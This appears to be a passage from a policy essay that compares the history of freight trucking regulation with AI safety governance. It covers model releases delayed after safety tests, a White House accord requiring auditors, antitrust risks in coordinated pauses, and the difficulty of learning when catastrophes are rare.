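Developers have also given up some speed for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, after its researchers raised concerns during testing (Reuters, carried in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026)). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). This is fairly strong evidence that internal tests can stop a product even when competition is close. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have delayed it by only weeks.

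Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is roughly what Gan's model would predict for a company acting alone, though the delay may have made Anthropic's next model safer.

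These cases can't show which tendency is stronger, because companies have an incentive to announce that they held back a model but not that they skipped a test. Nobody publishes a count of either, whereas GAO could compare hundreds of carriers using the same accident reports.

The leaders of these companies say they would prefer slower development. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined a call for it in September. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models two firms that would each stop if the other did. If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, both stop at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, or if each suspects that the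 other would never stop, they may race until disaster strikes despite being willing to stop.

### The auditors agreed with the White House

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now reported as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Gan points out that it has no penalties or limit on speed.

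Truck audits give some idea of how useful audits of AI companies might be. They seemed worthwhile, but many of their questions had little to do with accidents. AI auditors could make the same mistake by checking whether a company has a policy instead of whether its models are safe. Truck inspectors could compare their questions with crash records to find out which ones mattered, but auditors of AI companies will have no catastrophes to compare theirs with.

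Some large shippers refused to hire carriers without a satisfactory safety rating. AI customers may not be able to screen developers this way, because the AI accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. Truck inspectors also worked for the government, whereas AI companies hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to fail a company they depend on for their next contract.

### Antitrust and the protection of established companies

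Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Felstead lists several ways AI developers could cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing reports of failures and near misses, and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause probably carries the most legal risk, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Even unfounded fears of a lawsuit can discourage harmless cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what the law allows.

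The government could settle much of this by publishing guidance. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, helps lead the White House task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Gan notes that the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices.

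Trucking shows why regulators are wary of antitrust exemptions, since members of the rate bureaus used theirs to set prices together. AI developers could use meetings about safety to discuss prices or product plans. Safety cooperation is also harder to separate from anticompetitive agreements than it was in trucking, because developers that agree to do less research now are also agreeing to offer weaker products later.

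Critics make a similar charge about AI safety laws. Amodei's November essay proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training runs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The history of freight regulation partly supports this charge, since the larger trucking firms backed the 1935 law and later used it to keep competitors out.

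The Chicago researchers offer another explanation for why companies ask for regulation. A developer may want rules that slow it down because they also slow its rivals, which is selfish but not necessarily bad for the public. A proposed law is therefore better judged by what it does than by its supporters' motives. The ICC protected existing carriers' profits and turned newcomers away without inspecting their trucks. Amodei's proposals, as described, apply to the largest developers and concern the models themselves. They could still favor large companies, since a small developer may find it harder to pay for testing.

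Keeping competitors out might improve safety if fewer firms means less racing, as in the Chicago model. The trucking record offers little support for this, since thousands of firms entered after 1980 without any clear increase in crashes. But trucking firms were not racing for a single prize, as AI developers may be, so their record is weak evidence about AI.

### Learning without frequent accidents

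The biggest difference between freight and AI may be how much people can learn from experience. Trucks and trains have thousands of accidents every year, most of which kill nobody. Researchers could therefore see that carriers losing money had more accidents, and railroads could see which tracks needed repair. When a rule did not work, people could eventually see it in the accident figures, and Congress had time to try another.

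Waiting for accidents would be a poor way to learn about the risk of AI catastrophes. Suppose six developers each have a 1 percent chance each year of causing one, and competition raises this to 3 percent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would fall from 74 percent to 40 percent. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower risk, favoring it by less than two to one. A single catastrophe would be more informative, but it might be too large to recover from.

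Regulators also have less time with frontier AI than they had with trucking. The national standards for truck drivers' license tests took full effect in 1992, twelve years after the Motor Carrier Act. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Delay might also make restraint harder to arrange. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two evenly matched firms, with safety knowledge improving at a steady rate. In the model, both firms pause when their technology is only slightly ahead of what is safe, but race when it is far ahead.

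Small AI failures are common, and studying them should help in some cases. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood its instructions, the developer can look for the cause and fix it before the same fault does more damage. This works best when small and large failures have the same causes. Gan's model includes the danger of training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows, and accidents with weaker AI models may reveal little about that danger.

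Railroads have a milder version of this problem. Most injuries to railroad workers do not involve a moving train, so a railroad could greatly reduce slips and falls without making derailments less likely. Rule violations can also be a misleading measure of safety. The owner-operator fleets had more violations but slightly fewer injury crashes.

Airline researchers studied dangerous incidents because crashes were so rare, and AI researchers could do the same. Developers would need to agree on what counts as an incident and how to measure use, as trucking researchers do with miles driven. Otherwise the number of reports could rise because more people were using AI, or fall because companies had stopped reporting. Truckers failed to report many accidents even when the law required it.
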